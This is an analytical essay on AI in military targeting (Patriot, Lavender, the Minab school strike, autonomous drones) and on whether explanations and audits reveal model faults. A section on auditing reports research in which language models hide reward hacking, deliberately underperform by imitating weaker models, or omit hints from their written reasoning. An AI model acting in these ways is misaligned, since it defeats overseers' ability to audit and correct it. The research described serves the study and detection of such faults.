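Some of the best official findings about an automated weapon concern the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both of its crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

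A British board of inquiry examined the first case, and the Ministry of Defence published its findings in 2004. The Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad and did not fit the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, wasn't working. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no direct link to headquarters. They had about a minute to decide, and they had trained to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms.

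So the crew had almost nothing independent to check the machine's label against. They could have waited, but if the label had been right, the missile would have hit them.

In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. It found that the identification equipment had performed poorly, that air defence units shared too little information, and that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack. But Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

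The task force thought that up to 60 Patriot batteries might have had millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. If there were two million opportunities, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake, the expected number of shootdowns would be two. To show by testing alone that the chance is below one in a million, testers would need about three million independent trials without a mistake. Only a simulation could run that many, and it would have to include broken identification signals and missing radios.

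### Time for each target

US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That is one target every 86 seconds. The number of people needed to check them is

$$\text{reviewers} = \frac{\text{targets} \times \text{time per check}}{\text{time available}}$$

At 20 minutes each, 1,000 checks take about 333 hours. Finishing them in one day would require about 14 reviewers working 24 hours without a break. With 12-hour shifts, the command would need 28 people, or 56 if two people checked each target separately.

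Those are small numbers for the American military, so the pace of the strikes does not prove that checking them was impossible. The 86 seconds measure how fast the targets were hit, which may have little to do with how long anyone spent reviewing them. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* reports that American officials had developed potential targets in Iran over several years and added hundreds of new locations in the weeks before the attack. Two reviewers working eight hours a day could complete 333 hours of checks in three weeks.

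A building's use can change after an early check. A commander could combine a long review in advance with a two-minute look at a recent image just before the strike. For 1,000 targets, these looks would take about 33 hours of work, or 17 hours each for two people. A reviewer would notice a new playground but probably not a family that had moved into an old barracks.

Review time matters only if the reviewer has something to compare the nomination with. The label, the coordinates and the image the system used all come from the same source. A newer satellite photograph, a different sensor or a public map can contradict them. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026) says the law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A reviewer who only rereads the record when newer images are available has not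 met that requirement.

### Target nomination in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazines *+972* and *Local Call* published the testimony of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to them, the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after checking several hundred names and finding that about 90% were right. Some said they then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

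The Israeli military denied this. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently. It has openly described using another system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), to help produce targets quickly. Nobody outside the military has been able to examine Lavender or its records, so the public has to rely on the officers' testimony and the military's denial.

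If the testimony is accurate, confirming that a target was a man could not have caught a civilian man whom the system had confused with a fighter, even if the officers had spent more time on it. The check could catch the system's mistakes about women, because the officers believed that Hamas's military wing had no women. The officers said that the system sometimes marked police officers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

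A 10% error rate across 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Not everyone marked was attacked, and a rate from one sample may not apply to the whole list. The 90% accuracy figure measured agreement with intelligence officers' own judgments about who belonged to Hamas, and the officers said the army used a broader definition of a militant at some times than at others.

### Checks after a strike

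After an attack, analysts carry out a battle damage assessment, using new images and other intelligence to estimate what the weapon hit and whether the target can still function. They may never ask whether the target should have been on the target list. If a missile destroys a building at the recorded coordinates, analysts can count the strike as a success even if the soldiers who used the building moved out years earlier.

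The officers who described Lavender said the army often skipped this assessment for low-ranking targets to save time. If so, nobody would have checked whether the intended man was in the house, let alone whether he was a fighter.

A mistake enters the records only if someone notices it, reports it and persuades the armed force to accept it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 strikes hit the wrong target, and officials confirm one in 20 of those mistakes. The records will then show five errors, a rate of 0.5%, when the true rate is 10%. Anyone who judges the system by these records will greatly overrate it, and developers who use the records to retrain it will teach it that the other 95 wrong targets were correct.

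Official counts can also leave out whole categories of attack. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's count for 2025 did not include deaths from air strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. If one of those boats carried only fishermen, their deaths would be missing from the count.

Armed forces could better estimate how often strikes hit the wrong target by investigating a random sample of strikes, whether or not anyone had complained, just as a drug laboratory can test a random sample of rejected molecules. If 10 of 100 sampled strikes had hit the wrong target, the true rate would probably be between about 5% and 18%. Investigators often can't visit enemy territory, but they can interview witnesses by phone and compare images, as human rights groups already do. They would still miss errors that leave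 no trace, such as a strike on a civilian whose neighbours are too frightened to talk.

### The school in Minab

Some mistakes are obvious after a strike. On the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises an investigation by Bloomberg News. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites Iranian state media's higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers.

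The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The New Arab reports that satellite images from about 2016 show the school fenced off from the base, with its own entrance. According to the Free Press Journal, an intelligence analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note was stored in a separate system, and the main targeting database continued to list the school as a Guard facility.

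Few official findings are public. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. This legal conclusion does not settle what part AI played. The Pentagon began its own inquiry in March. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the inquiry had been all but complete for months, but that officials intended to withhold the results until after the elections at the earliest.

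Unnamed officials are therefore the source of what is known about the American inquiry, and their accounts changed over the year. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they blamed on a common kind of human mistake. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. By the autumn, Bloomberg's sources listed excessive reliance on AI among several causes. Both accounts could be true. The wrong label came from old intelligence, and too much trust in software might explain why nobody corrected it.

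No public evidence establishes that an AI system proposed the school as a target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day while running inside Maven. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in selecting the targets. The school may have been on a target list for years.

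The claim that software shortened the review has more support. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that staff used to spend hours preparing target lists, and that Maven helped cut much of that work to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. A faster tool need not mean a worse check, since staff could have used the time saved to look at newer photographs. But the same people also said that the order for a huge opening attack had left less time to finalise targets.

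The accounts are hardest to reconcile on warnings. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to detect old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for data quality or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. But three sources told CNN that the target-development platform contained alerts for staff to verify old intelligence again, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Harici, also citing CNN, adds that a senior officer had to approve each target before it went onto a strike list.

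If the warnings appeared and officers overrode them, the software worked as intended. If no warning appeared because Maven was never meant to give one, the staff had misunderstood what they were using. A line in the system's written context of use saying that it does not check the age of its data might have prevented that. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* suggests that someone may instead have set the platform up badly, since planners can choose which data such platforms use and have them flag old records. The system's logs should show the date of each image, whether a warning appeared and who dismissed it.

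Semafor points out that reviewers with only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. More reviewers with the same record would probably have approved the target too. Bloomberg's sources said that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, whose job includes mapping where civilians are, reviewed the site. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme behind this work in 2025.

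Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies. Someone familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. That is encouraging but gives little indication of how many it misses. The Pentagon could find out by running it on old target lists that contain known mistakes, including Minab.

### Drones without a link

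The evidence from Ukraine is even thinner. In June 2026 the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told journalists about a test about two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, relaying *New Scientist*, describes ten quadcopters that flew three to five kilometres to the front and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which an AI model looked for targets and attacked them. The operators had no link to the drones and received no video.

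Afterwards a unit sent piloted drones to see what had happened. It found a couple of dead soldiers and a truck, and concluded that the autonomous drones had hit them. *Potrjeno* (2026) reports that the scene resembled those left by ordinary Ukrainian drones, so the conclusion is plausible, but an ordinary drone could also have killed the soldiers. Kokhanovskyy did not oversee the test, and accounts differ on his part in it. HuffPost Greece reports that he supplied the technology, while *Potrjeno* reports that the drones were not his company's.

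According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and Kokhanovskyy said nobody had used the technology on a large scale. An officer not involved in the test said his unit always keeps an operator in control.

The piloted drones could show that something had died, but not what each autonomous drone had seen or attacked, or how many had found nothing. They also could not show whether one of the soldiers had been wounded or trying to surrender, in which case the law would have protected him. Kokhanovskyy said the autonomous drones would kill anything they found in the area. The main safeguard was therefore the choice of area, and a commander could check this in advance by confirming that no civilians were there.

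Homeland Security News Wire also describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Investigators found an Nvidia chip and cameras in the wreckage but apparently no antenna for contacting an operator, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone but weaker evidence that it chose those people, because a drone can also use its cameras to navigate to a point that someone set before launch. If the software on the chip survived, it might show whether the drone chose its target.

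### Was opacity to blame?

To separate opacity from other causes, an investigator can ask whether the same mistake would have happened with a model that everyone could read.

| Case | Reported causes | Strength of the evidence | Would a readable model have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot (Tornado), 2003 | Broad classification rules, a failed identification signal, missing communications, a minute to decide | Published official inquiries | Little: engineers could already read the rules, and the crew had no time to |
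| Gaza, from 2023 | Loose definition of a militant, very short checks, known errors accepted | Anonymous testimony, which the Israeli military disputes | Perhaps, if officers had time to read the reasons |
| Minab, 2026 | Outdated record, haste, fewer civilian-harm staff, possibly too much trust in software | Unnamed officials describing an unpublished inquiry | Probably not: it would have used the same wrong record |
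| Ukraine, around 2024 | No known error; a rule to attack anything in an area | One drone maker's account of a test he did not oversee | Unknown: nobody recorded what the drones saw |

The Gaza testimony is the best evidence that opacity may have mattered. An officer who could see that the system had marked a man because of a second-hand phone might have rejected the nomination. But according to the officers, the army did not require them to examine why the system had chosen someone, and 20 seconds would hardly have been enough time to do so. By their account, haste and the army's rules were therefore much to blame, however the system worked.

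These cases can't show that opacity rarely causes wrong attacks, because failures of data and procedure are easier to find than errors inside a network. An investigator can discover an outdated record by reading a database. If a network picked out a house because its roof resembled a warehouse in the training images, the investigator would first have to suspect an error, and would then need the original image and the exact version of the network.

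## Whether explanations show what the model computed

Suppose an investigator has the original image and the right version of the network, and uses an attribution method to find out why the network picked out the house. If the heat map highlights the roof, the explanation seems reasonable, because the roof looks like a warehouse's. But it would seem just as reasonable if the network had actually relied on the road next to the house. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, whether or not it is plausible, and nobody can tell whether it matches just by looking at it.

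Drug researchers have the same difficulty. *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs’ Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions* (Mahindran, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares four attribution methods on networks trained to predict how strongly drugs bind to two families of proteins. For each drug, the researchers took the half of the atoms that each method ranked highest, then divided the number of atoms picked by all four methods by the number picked by at least one. The average was about 0.15 for one family and 0.16 for the other. Four random halves would give about 0.07, so the methods agreed more than chance would predict, but not by much. All four also rely on gradients, so they could agree because they share a fault.

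The atoms that all four methods picked tended to be close to the protein. In one protein family, the kinases, they made up nearly 76% of the drug atoms within 2 ångströms of the binding pocket, but only 15% of those within 3 ångströms. Mahindran and colleagues conclude that the methods can identify chemically meaningful parts of a drug. However, atoms that aren't bonded rarely come as close as 2 ångströms, so the 76% probably comes from only a few atoms. The picked atoms also tended to be on the outside of the molecule, where a drug touches its protein regardless of what the network computed. So these results are better evidence that the explanations are plausible than that they are faithful.

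To test faithfulness, researchers need a case where they already know the right explanation.

### Invented rules for binding

In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018), McCloskey, Taly and colleagues created such cases by inventing 16 rules that decide whether a molecule "binds". Under one rule, a molecule binds if it contains a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl ring, which are three common groups of atoms. They used each rule to label real molecules from a database, then trained networks to predict the labels. They chose the molecules so that every combination of present and absent groups was equally common. The labels contained no experimental error, and the right explanation was the atoms named in the rule.

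For the rule about the amine, ether and phenyl ring, one network scored 0.995, meaning it would score a random binding molecule above a random non-binding one 99.5% of the time. The researchers scored the attributions in a similar way, by comparing atoms within each molecule. If three atoms belong to the rule and four don't, there are 12 ways to pair an atom from the rule with one outside it. If the atom from the rule gets more credit in nine of those pairs, the attribution score is 9/12, or 0.75. The average for this rule was only 0.7, while random credit would score 0.5.

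Such a low score may mean that the network learned the rule but the attribution method showed it incorrectly, or that the network learned something else and the method showed that correctly.

To find out which, the researchers took a molecule that the network had given a 97% probability of binding. The attribution had assigned some of the credit to ring atoms that were irrelevant to the rule. The researchers altered those atoms and inserted an extra carbon between them and the amine. The new molecule still contained all three groups, so it still bound according to the rule, but the network's probability fell to 20%. The network had evidently relied on what surrounded the amine. The attribution had therefore credited those atoms correctly, and its low score reflected a fault in the network. For every rule without a high attribution score, the researchers found at least one molecule that the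 network misclassified.

A network with a wrong rule could still score 0.995 because the test molecules came from the same database as the training molecules. If amines in that database usually have certain neighbours, a network that also relies on those neighbours will rarely make a mistake. Balancing the three groups did not remove such patterns.

These experiments are strong evidence against the networks but weaker evidence for attribution in general. The researchers chose the alterations by hand and did not report results for equally small changes to atoms that had received no credit. If those changes had caused errors just as often, the attributions would have been little help.

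McCloskey and colleagues also suggested using invented labels with real drug data. A chemist with a hypothesis about which groups make a drug bind can relabel the molecules to match it, train a network on the new labels and check the attributions. The researchers tried this with ADRB2, a protein that some asthma drugs act on. Their hypothesis required a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain ending in a charged amine. The network predicted the labels perfectly, but its attribution score was 0.11, because only the charged amine consistently got credit. When the researchers altered a molecule so it no longer fitted the hypothesis, the network still gave it a 99.5% probability of binding.

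So even with perfect labels, the network did not learn the rule from these molecules. A network trained on real measurements of the same molecules could easily have a similar weakness. The test can't show whether the hypothesis is true.

### Why models learn the wrong rule

Simpler models can learn wrong rules too. Sundar and Colwell (2020), in *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*, tested three standard kinds, including logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. Under one of their rules, a molecule could be active only if it had a benzene ring, an alkyne and a hydroxyl group. Yet benzene was not among the 20 features most closely associated with activity. Some ethers were on that list, although they weren't part of the rule, because ethers often occur together with benzene rings and alkynes in the database they used.

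Adding inactive molecules that had some, but not all, of the required groups made the models less likely to miss a required group, but they still assigned importance to irrelevant ones. Sundar and Colwell therefore warn chemists not to trust an attribution just because the model predicts well. They also say that if two accurate models give different attributions for the same molecule, at least one attribution must be wrong. That is reasonable if "wrong" means wrong about the chemistry, but because of the Rashomon effect, the attributions may each be faithful to their own model.

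Real drug data can encourage a crude shortcut, in which a model predicts whether a molecule is active without using the protein. Hadfield, Scantlebury and Deane (2023), in *Exploring the ability of machine learning-based virtual screening models*, surrounded each molecule with random points that stood in for a protein. In their simpler experiment, a molecule was active if one of its atoms came within 4 ångströms of a matching point, which should be impossible to predict without the points. But when the researchers used molecules from a popular collection of drug data and kept their original labels, a model given only the molecules was right 99% of the time for one protein, on data with equal numbers of active and inactive molecules, because the active molecules looked different from the inactive ones.

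Models that did see the points could take the same shortcut. One model's attribution score was 0.56 when trained on the molecules for that protein and 0.78 when trained on molecules without this bias. A neural network that received the exact position of every atom also scored lower on most of the biased collections, though on one its score rose from 0.85 to 0.93.

### Checking the explanation instead of the model

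A low attribution score for a trained network may be the fault of the network or of the explanation. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, reduced this uncertainty by testing networks on very easy questions about 50,000 real molecules, such as whether a molecule contains boron. Their best network was almost always right. When they replaced the boron atoms with carbon, its performance score fell from 99.8 to 0 out of 100, so it had almost certainly relied on the boron. On a harder task that involved many patterns, the score fell only from 94 to 40, so the network may have used other clues as well.

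The integrated gradients method was fairly good at finding a pattern that was present, with an average score of 0.85. But it also highlighted at least one atom in, on average, about 61% of the molecules without the pattern, where it should have highlighted none. A chemist who asked why a network had found nothing wrong with a molecule could end up studying an irrelevant atom. Another method, PGMExplainer, wrongly highlighted atoms in only about 2% of molecules but was worse at finding patterns that were present.

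Defenders of attribution could reply that the explanation is faithful if the network responds more strongly to some atoms than others even when the pattern is missing. Proszewska and colleagues accept that they cannot fully guarantee their network used only the intended atoms.

Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, removed this doubt by setting the weights of 14 networks by hand. Each network detects one chemical pattern, and none made a mistake across millions of molecules. Because the networks never learned from data, they could not have picked up a shortcut, so any error in an explanation came from the explanation method.

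Integrated gradients did best. For 11 of the 14 networks, it ranked every atom in the pattern above every other atom in all the test molecules. But when the researchers changed how the networks combined the results for individual atoms into a final answer, integrated gradients did this for only one network, even though the networks classified the molecules exactly as before. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, two methods designed for this kind of network, mostly did no better than chance.

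One of the errors came from the path that integrated gradients follows from the baseline to the molecule. In one molecule, a carbon atom outside the pattern did not affect the network's final answer, but it did affect the output partway along the path, when all the atoms were only partly "on". The method counted that influence and gave the carbon more credit than some atoms in the pattern. Real molecules have no partly "on" atoms, so part of the explanation described how the network behaves on inputs it will never receive.

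Matuszek and colleagues then built two networks that give identical answers for real molecules. They added redundant calculations involving neighbouring atoms to one of them, and in its explanations the credit spread to atoms that did not matter. Their experiments show that this can happen, though they do not claim that it is common in trained networks. An auditor cannot easily tell from a single explanation whether it has happened.

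The most encouraging results come from toxicity prediction. Walter, Webb and Gillet (2024), in *Interpreting Neural Network Models for Toxicity Prediction by Extracting Learned Chemical Features*, labelled more than 7,000 compounds with a program that looks for groups of atoms known to cause mutations. They trained a network on these labels and applied integrated gradients to the compounds it correctly identified as toxic. The median attribution score was 0.964, compared with 0.905 for a network trained on laboratory results. However, common toxic groups dominate these figures. When the researchers averaged the scores separately for each type of group, about 31% of the types scored below 0.8 with the program's labels.

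Toxicity may be an easier case because a single toxic group is enough for the program to label a compound toxic. In the experiments by McCloskey and colleagues, rules about a single group had attribution scores of at least 0.97, and most of the low scores came from rules that combined several groups. Chemists may therefore have more reason to trust an attribution when looking for one toxic group than when looking for the combination of features that makes a drug bind.

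### Random weights, planted cues and a mathematical limit

Researchers can also test an explanation method without knowing the right explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image networks with random ones, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heat map that describes the network should change. Heat maps made from plain gradients did, but those from a popular method called guided backpropagation hardly changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers, which strongly influence the network's answer. Guided backpropagation seemed mostly to trace edges in the image.

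Proszewska and colleagues also tested guided backpropagation, one of the four methods that Mahindran and colleagues compared. It was the best at finding patterns that were present, but it also singled out atoms in about 59% of the molecules without the pattern. Networks for molecules differ from those for images, so the method may not fail for the same reason in both. Still, a method can highlight the right places partly because of how the input looks.

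Passing the randomisation test proves little, because a method that produced random noise would also give a different heat map each time. As a related control, Sundar and Colwell trained the same kind of model on random labels and divided each method's attribution score by its score on the random-label model, so that a method could not score well just by highlighting atoms that stand out in any molecule.

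Auditors usually have to find false cues they don't already know about, which is a harder test of explanations. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues planted cues in training images, confirmed that the networks relied on them, and applied several kinds of explanation. They report that the methods worked poorly when the user did not know what to look for, especially if the cue was something like a blurred background, which a heat map can't easily show. Some methods also suggested that a network relied on a planted cue when it didn't.

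*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves that for flexible models such as neural networks, some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at some simple questions, such as whether slightly increasing an input would raise or lower the output. The proof applies to methods in which the credit adds up to the change in the model's output from the baseline, and the credit for the sum of two models equals the sum of their credits. Integrated gradients and the Shapley method meet both conditions.

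A model with one input shows why. Suppose $x$ measures how easily a molecule dissolves in fat. The baseline is 0, the molecule has $x = 1$, and two models predict its activity:

$$F(x) = x, \qquad G(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

$F$ and $G$ both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 for the molecule, so the input gets a credit of exactly 1 under each. But at $x = 1$ the slope of $F$ is 1 and the slope of $G$ is −1. If a chemist makes the molecule slightly more soluble in fat, the prediction will rise under $F$ and fall under $G$, and she can't tell from the credit which to expect.

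The theorem shows what can go wrong with attributions, not that they are usually useless. To see how a change to a molecule would affect the prediction, the chemist can simply run the model on the changed molecule. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test for such questions.

### Hunting for a hidden objective

Mechanistic interpretability can give better evidence than a heat map that a part of a network matters, but the names researchers give to those parts are less reliable. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) applied the randomisation test to sparse autoencoders and found that, by a common automated measure, features from language models with random weights could seem about as easy to interpret as features from trained models. A sensible name for a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the concept.

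Whether an explanation is useful is a separate question from whether it shows what the model computed. In March 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported that classifiers using sparse autoencoder features were worse at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests than simple classifiers trained directly on the network's activity.

In the closest thing to a realistic audit, one team hides something in a model and others try to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers, and not to reveal that it did so. For example, the program supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (2026), which introduces a collection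 of models with hidden behaviours, reports that three of the four succeeded.

The teams could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that success relied heavily on samples of the training data. The team without this data failed, but it also couldn't look inside the network, so the contest can't show how much the interpretability tools contributed. Four teams are also too few to give a useful success rate. If these were a random sample of auditing teams, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

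In another contest, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues (2025), one team trained some models to do worse on tests than they could and left others honest. The auditors couldn't reliably tell the two kinds apart. Querying the models failed because the dishonest ones convincingly imitated weaker models. Training a dishonest model on a single correct demonstration restored its full performance, but the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding its ability.

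A contest with human teams is hard to repeat because a team that knows the answer can't look for it again. *AuditBench* therefore supplies many models, so that researchers can compare tools across different behaviours and ways of hiding them. It also trains the models not to reveal these behaviours when asked, since an auditor could otherwise find them easily.

Even when researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they may not have a reliable right answer to check an audit against. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, from November 2026, screened 13 models from this collection before using them. Only seven showed their supposed behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, the reason may be that the behaviour is barely there.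 The paper reports that its own method worked on all seven models that passed the screening, but seven successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 35%.

All these contests use deliberately planted faults. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can depend heavily on how researchers trained the hidden behaviour into a model, and that it is unclear whether tools that find planted behaviours will also find ones that arise naturally. The paper judges a tool by whether it helps someone predict the model's behaviour better than they could without the tool. This is a sensible standard for auditors too, since they could often have learned what the tool told them by querying the model.

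### When a model writes down its reasons

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting a hint in the question. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%.

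The models could easily use those hints without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment in 2025 with hints that took several steps to work out. The models' written reasoning almost always showed that they had used the hint. Written reasoning may therefore be a better guide to long calculations than to simple influences. A chemistry model that has to work through a ten-step synthesis probably needs to write the steps down, but it could favour a molecule because the prompt called it promising, without mentioning this.

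These models date from 2025, and newer ones are not necessarily easier to follow. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. Monitorability is how well someone can detect what a model is doing from its reasoning.

### Finding a fault and ruling one out

An explanation that is sometimes wrong can still help an auditor find a fault, because the auditor can test what it suggests. Showing that a network has no fault is much harder, because the auditor must then trust that the explanation is complete.

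| Method | What it can establish | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution alone | A suspicion worth testing | A cue that the method missed or blurred |
| Attribution, then altered inputs | A real fault in the cases tested | Faults that nobody thought to test |
| Switching off an internal feature | That the feature affects the output | Other features with the same effect |
| Search for a hidden objective | A specific objective, once behaviour confirms it | Objectives unlike those used to test the tools |
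| Written reasoning | A bad reason that the model writes down, if changing it changes the answer | Influences the model never mentions |

The value of a clean audit depends on what share of faults auditors catch. Suppose 10% of networks have a serious hidden fault, and the auditors never raise a false alarm. If they catch 75% of the faults, a network that passes still has a 2.7% chance of having one. If they catch only 25%, the chance is 7.7%, only slightly below the 10% chance before the audit. Contests with planted faults are the main way to estimate the catch rate, and nobody knows how well those estimates apply to drug models or targeting systems.

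Auditors can draw stronger conclusions when they test for a specific fault. In the house example, they could edit the road out of 300 representative images of houses and rerun the network. If its answer never changed, they could conclude with 95% confidence that removing the road changes the answer for fewer than about 1% of such images, but they would learn nothing about the effect of the fence.

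## Whether people catch the system's errors

An auditor with enough time can edit 300 images to test one suspicion about a network, but most people who check an AI system see its outputs one at a time and must accept or reject each. They can catch errors this way, but they can also reject correct outputs.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. Reviewers catch 40% of the errors, which removes 20. They also overturn 3% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 28 or 29 new errors. The review has therefore increased the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 58 or 59.

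If the system gets a share $e$ of its decisions wrong, and reviewers catch a share $c$ of the errors and overturn a share $f$ of the correct decisions, review reduces the number of errors only if

$$c\,e > f\,(1-e)$$

When 5% of the decisions are wrong, reviewers catch more errors than they introduce only if the share of errors they catch ($c$) is more than 19 times the share of correct decisions they overturn ($f$). Reviewers who catch 40% of the errors therefore have to overturn less than about 2.1% of the correct decisions, and reviewers who overturn 3% of the correct decisions have to catch more than 57% of the errors.

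| Reviewers | Errors missed | Correct decisions overturned | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Catch 40%, overturn 3% | 30 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| Catch 60%, overturn 3% | 20 | 28.5 | 48.5 |
| Catch 40%, overturn 1% | 30 | 9.5 | 39.5 |

When a system makes far more correct decisions than errors, reviewers help more by overturning fewer correct decisions than by catching more errors. They also find it harder to improve on a system as it gets better. If only 1% of its decisions are wrong, the share of errors they catch ($c$) has to be more than 99 times the share of correct decisions they overturn ($f$) for review to help. Kahn (2025) notes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

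The totals in the table treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If the 1,000 decisions are proposals to attack, a wrong attack may be ten times as bad as sparing a lawful target. The harm without review is then 50 × 10, or 500. With the original reviewers it is 30 × 10 + 28.5, or about 329, so the same review becomes worth having. For a chemist, rejecting a good molecule may be the worse mistake, because it could mean losing a medicine, while testing a bad molecule wastes only one assay.

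### Readable models and missed mistakes

Advocates of readable models expect people to notice a bad prediction more easily when they can see the calculation behind it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online volunteers, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some volunteers saw the model's formula, which in its simpler version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw only the predictions, which were the same for both groups.

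In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the simpler formula were better at guessing the model's predictions. The model priced one apartment much too high because it had one bedroom and three bathrooms. But people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, had the same result.

People with a model did better on ordinary apartments than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions. Their changes therefore made good predictions worse on average. They also corrected bad predictions too little.

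Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. Their fourth experiment, with 800 people, supports this. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, people corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

A readable model can still be useful to an auditor. The researchers chose the odd apartments by reading the formula and noticing that it overvalued bathrooms. Reading the formula helped them find a general fault in the model, but it did not help volunteers judge a single price.

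### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors also follow wrong AI advice, even in their own field. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases. The Hospitalist reports that, across 13 US states, 226 clinicians received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone. Normal predictions with explanations raised accuracy 4.4 percentage points above the clinicians' unaided level. With deliberately biased models, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

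An explanation can show what is wrong with a model's reasoning and still fail to warn the person reading it. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The format may be to blame, since a clinician who sees a highlighted bone may not realise that the model is using its density to diagnose a lung disease.

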